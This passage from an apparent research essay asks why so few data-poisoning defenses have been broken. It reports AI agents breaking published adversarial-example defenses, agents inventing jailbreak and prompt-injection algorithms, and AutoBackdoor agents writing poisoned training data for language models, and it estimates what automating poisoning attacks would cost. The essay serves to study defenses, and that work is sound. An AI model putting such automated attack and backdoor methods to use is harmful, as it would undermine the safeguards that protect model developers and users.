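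In the first version, from March 2025, the best model broke 11 of the 51 published defenses, or 21%. Most of its failures came before the attack. It got 31 defenses into a form it could work with and obtained a usable gradient from 22 of them. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a programming library. In the final version, published later that year, Carlini and colleagues report that a newer model broke 30% of the published defenses, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones.

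Model fees for these attempts were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in the first version, and a full evaluation, apparently of all 75 defenses, took 24 to 56 hours on a single GPU. Carlini and colleagues caution that some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned, so a successful attack doesn't always definitively break the defense. But these results are from 2025, and current models are much better at this kind of programming.

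Agents have also begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents proposed, coded and tested new attack algorithms in a loop, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods for jailbreaking and prompt injection. *Claudini* recommends such automated research as the minimum test for any new defense.

No one appears to have published an equivalent for poisoning. The closest is AutoBackdoor, in which Li and colleagues had agents design triggers and write poisoned training data for language models without human help. But the agents don't study a particular defense to find its weak point.

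Automating poisoning attacks would reduce labor costs more than computing costs. If a training run takes an hour and a half and each idea needs six runs, an agent with one GPU could test two or three ideas a day, and one with 20 GPUs could test about 50. That is slow compared with testing adversarial-example attacks, but many university groups could afford it, at least for small image classifiers. Messy code would probably be a bigger problem than it was in AutoAdvExBench, because the agent has to get the whole training procedure to run, not just a finished model.

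### Which explanations fit best

Undercounting is the best-supported explanation, since anyone can check it by reading the tables in attack papers. Correcting for it narrows the gap but doesn't explain why only one team has carried out a mass re-evaluation of poisoning defenses. The best explanation for that is a combination of few specialists, little credit for breaking a single defense, and slow experiments. Slow experiments alone would not have stopped researchers who already train thousands of networks, but they discourage the patient trial and error that broke so many adversarial-example defenses. This is consistent with the use of small models in the most thorough attacks on training-data defenses.

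The evidence that fewer defenses have been broken because they are sounder is much weaker. Poisoning attacks broke four of the seven graph defenses that Mujkanovic and colleagues chose in advance, and the other three lost most of their advantage under poisoning or had never been tested against it. SPECTRE, the best of the filters in Case 2, failed against an attacker who changed fewer than 1% of the training images. Some defenses against data-only attackers may still be harder to break than their counterparts for adversarial examples, and training against poison is a reasonable candidate.

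Automated attacks that need little human time could help separate these explanations. If the main obstacle has been a lack of people and time, the number of broken poisoning defenses should rise quickly once AI agents take on the work. If agents make a serious effort and many of the defenses hold, the evidence that they are sound will be much stronger than it is now.
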